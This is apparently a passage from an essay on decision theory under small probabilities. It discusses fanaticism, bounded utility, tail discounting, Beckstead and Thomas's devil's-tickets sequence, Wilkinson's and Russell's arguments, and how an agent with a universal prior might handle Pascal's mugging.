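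Tarsney uses this kind of sequence to prove a theorem. Suppose that every outcome could be better, that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one, and that preferences are never circular. Then no agent can always prefer a fixed sure improvement to every sufficiently small shift in probability. Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid circular preferences only because they sometimes favour the small shift. For example, if a flourishing future is already likely and close to the bound, saving one more life adds almost nothing to expected utility, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction may add more.

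Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that ignoring small probabilities also breaks dominance, the rule that an option is better if it is never worse and sometimes better. An agent that ignores a one-in-a-billion risk of death is indifferent between two otherwise identical jobs when only one carries that risk. A tie-breaking rule would make it choose the safer job, but it would still switch to the riskier one for an extra penny in wages, however bad the ignored outcome was.

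In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith tries to defend the practice of ignoring small risks by adding a second notion of risk that doesn't depend on probability. An agent with the universal prior would then need something besides the prior to decide which hypotheses to ignore, because the prior supplies only probabilities.

### The devil's tickets

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. In an example from Harris's *Summary* of a paper by Hayden Wilkinson, someone with £1,500 can either buy mosquito nets, which will probably save a life, or support a project to run conscious minds on computers forever, which will almost certainly fail. A fanatic supports the project if its payoff is large enough.

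The best-known argument for the view uses a chain of small trades. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years promised | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
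| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade seems worth making, but someone who makes them all will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory is unattractive in one of three ways. A reckless theory favors making all the trades, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. A timid theory rejects at least one trade, however much it would multiply the payoff, even though it lowers the probability by only 0.1%. The third kind of theory ranks each ticket above the one before but does not rank the last above the first.

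An agent with bounded utility is timid. If the years already promised are worth more than 99.9% of the maximum utility, the gain from another trade can't make up for the lost probability. An agent that uses tail discounting is also timid, since it refuses a trade that would take the probability below the threshold.

Timid theories also make decisions depend on people whom the agent can't affect. In the example with a limit of 10 billion, saving a billion lives normally adds about 997 million to utility. If another galaxy already contains 100 billion good lives, saving the same billion people adds less than 8. Beckstead and Thomas find it hard to believe that distant strangers could make so much difference to the value of saving people here.

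Reckless theories have problems that are at least as serious. Under them, a gamble can be better than each of its possible outcomes, as in Lin's case, and any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible and must choose between building a utopia and researching ways to achieve infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue until they are completely certain that it will fail.

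A bounded utility function may not prevent recklessness if an agent is unsure which values are correct. Suppose the agent gives some weight to a theory with bounded utility u₁ and some to a theory with unbounded utility u₂. Under assumptions that many supporters of expected utility accept, its overall utility is a weighted sum, α₁u₁ + α₂u₂, with both weights positive. This sum is unbounded however small α₂ is. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the agent could avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most probable, but it would then ignore its doubts about that theory.

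### Ancient lives and distant galaxies

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Its most striking argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Suppose someone prefers a safe good to a particular long shot. Adding the unknown value of those ancient lives to both options can make the long shot stochastically dominate the safe good, meaning that it has at least as high a chance of reaching any given total value and a higher chance of reaching some totals.

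Almost everyone accepts that an option that dominates in this way is better, so this person should now choose the long shot. But if historians discovered exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, the person would go back to the safe option, whatever the historians had found. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to choose the long shot now while knowing that you would switch whatever you learned, and concludes that the person should prefer the long shot from the start.

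*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that fanatics face the same difficulty. The argument for fanaticism assumes that if one option isn't better than another under any possible answer to a question, it isn't better before we know the answer. If the second of two separate St. Petersburg games has slightly larger prizes, it stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But once we know what the second game has paid, it is worth only a finite amount, and a fanatic would rather have a ticket for the first. The fanatic therefore has to reject the argument's assumption.

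Russell raises a similar problem for the argument about distant galaxies. Let lottery W create 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each creates one fewer life in every case, so W is better than either. If distant events didn't affect which lottery is better here, running W in two galaxies would be better than running X in one and Y in the other.

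But we can link the lotteries with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one less than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Both lotteries still have the right probabilities, but together they always create twice as many lives as W, the same total as running W in both galaxies. Someone who counts only the number of lives, without limit, must therefore also let distant events affect which lottery is better.

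Arguments for fanaticism can still work if we restrict their principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell doubts that we should trust the restricted principles when the general ones fail, but doesn't claim that fanaticism is false. Not making that claim seems right, since bounded theories can't avoid these contradictions without implying other odd results.

Tarsney prefers a middle position that lets an agent leave some options unranked. The agent can refuse long shots without holding that everyone should, as long as its choices are consistent over time. In the wheel example, it could accept 999 deals and then refuse the last, because accepting would leave it with less than it started with on every slot. Refusing avoids a circle, but by then the agent has given up the million on all but one slot.

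### When the outcomes come from programs

Wilkinson's case for fanaticism is strongest for gambles with few outcomes. An agent with the universal prior never faces such a gamble, because infinitely many programs remain possible whatever it does. With unbounded utility, the expected utilities of paying and refusing the mugger are usually both infinite or undefined, so the agent can't justify paying by comparing them. Even if it accepts fanaticism, it needs a further rule for comparing such expected utilities. Tarsney's middle position allows the agent to refuse the mugger, but where expected utilities don't rank any of its options, the position may also allow it to pay, or to do almost anything else.

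Ignoring every program whose probability is below a threshold makes the sums finite, because only finitely many programs can reach the threshold. The agent has to apply the threshold after updating on its evidence, because otherwise it would throw out our best physics, which may have a prior probability of around 1 in 10^4,800. Even after updating, the agent faces the same problem as with the fire in a particular minute. It could discard a plausible theory with 100 million detailed versions because each version is below the threshold, while keeping a less plausible theory that has only one version.

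Tail discounting avoids this because it depends on how good the outcomes are, regardless of how many programs lead to them. If every outcome has a finite utility, it also gives a finite expected value under any prior, because the remaining outcomes all lie between two finite limits. But those limits can still be enormous. If the prior assigns a total probability of 1% to worlds in which the agent's act decides the fate of at least 10^30 people, a cut-off of 0.01% leaves most of that probability in place.

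Bounded utility is the most dependable of these responses, since it makes expected utility finite without a threshold and satisfies the infinite version of Independence. It doesn't correct a prior that assigns nearly all its probability to something false, and it can make the agent's choices depend on tiny worlds instead of enormous ones. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that distant galaxies contain 100 billion good lives, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a world in which the galaxies are only a backdrop. With the limit of 10 billion, saving a billion people here adds less than 8 to utility in the first world but 997 million in the second. Nearly all the expected benefit of saving them then comes from a hypothesis the agent thinks is almost certainly false.

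The agent also can't tell when it has considered enough programs. Leaving out programs with a total probability of ε changes an act's expected utility by at most b · ε, which is negligible if ε is small enough. But the total probability of the remaining programs shrinks too slowly for any general method to determine when it has fallen below a given ε.

The choice of machine still matters. If a hypothesis's program is 20 bits shorter on another machine, its prior weight rises by a factor of about a million. This can increase the hypothesis's influence on a decision as much as raising the bound from a million to a trillion would. An agent can choose its bound by asking how much it cares about very large numbers of lives, but its values don't determine which machine it should use.
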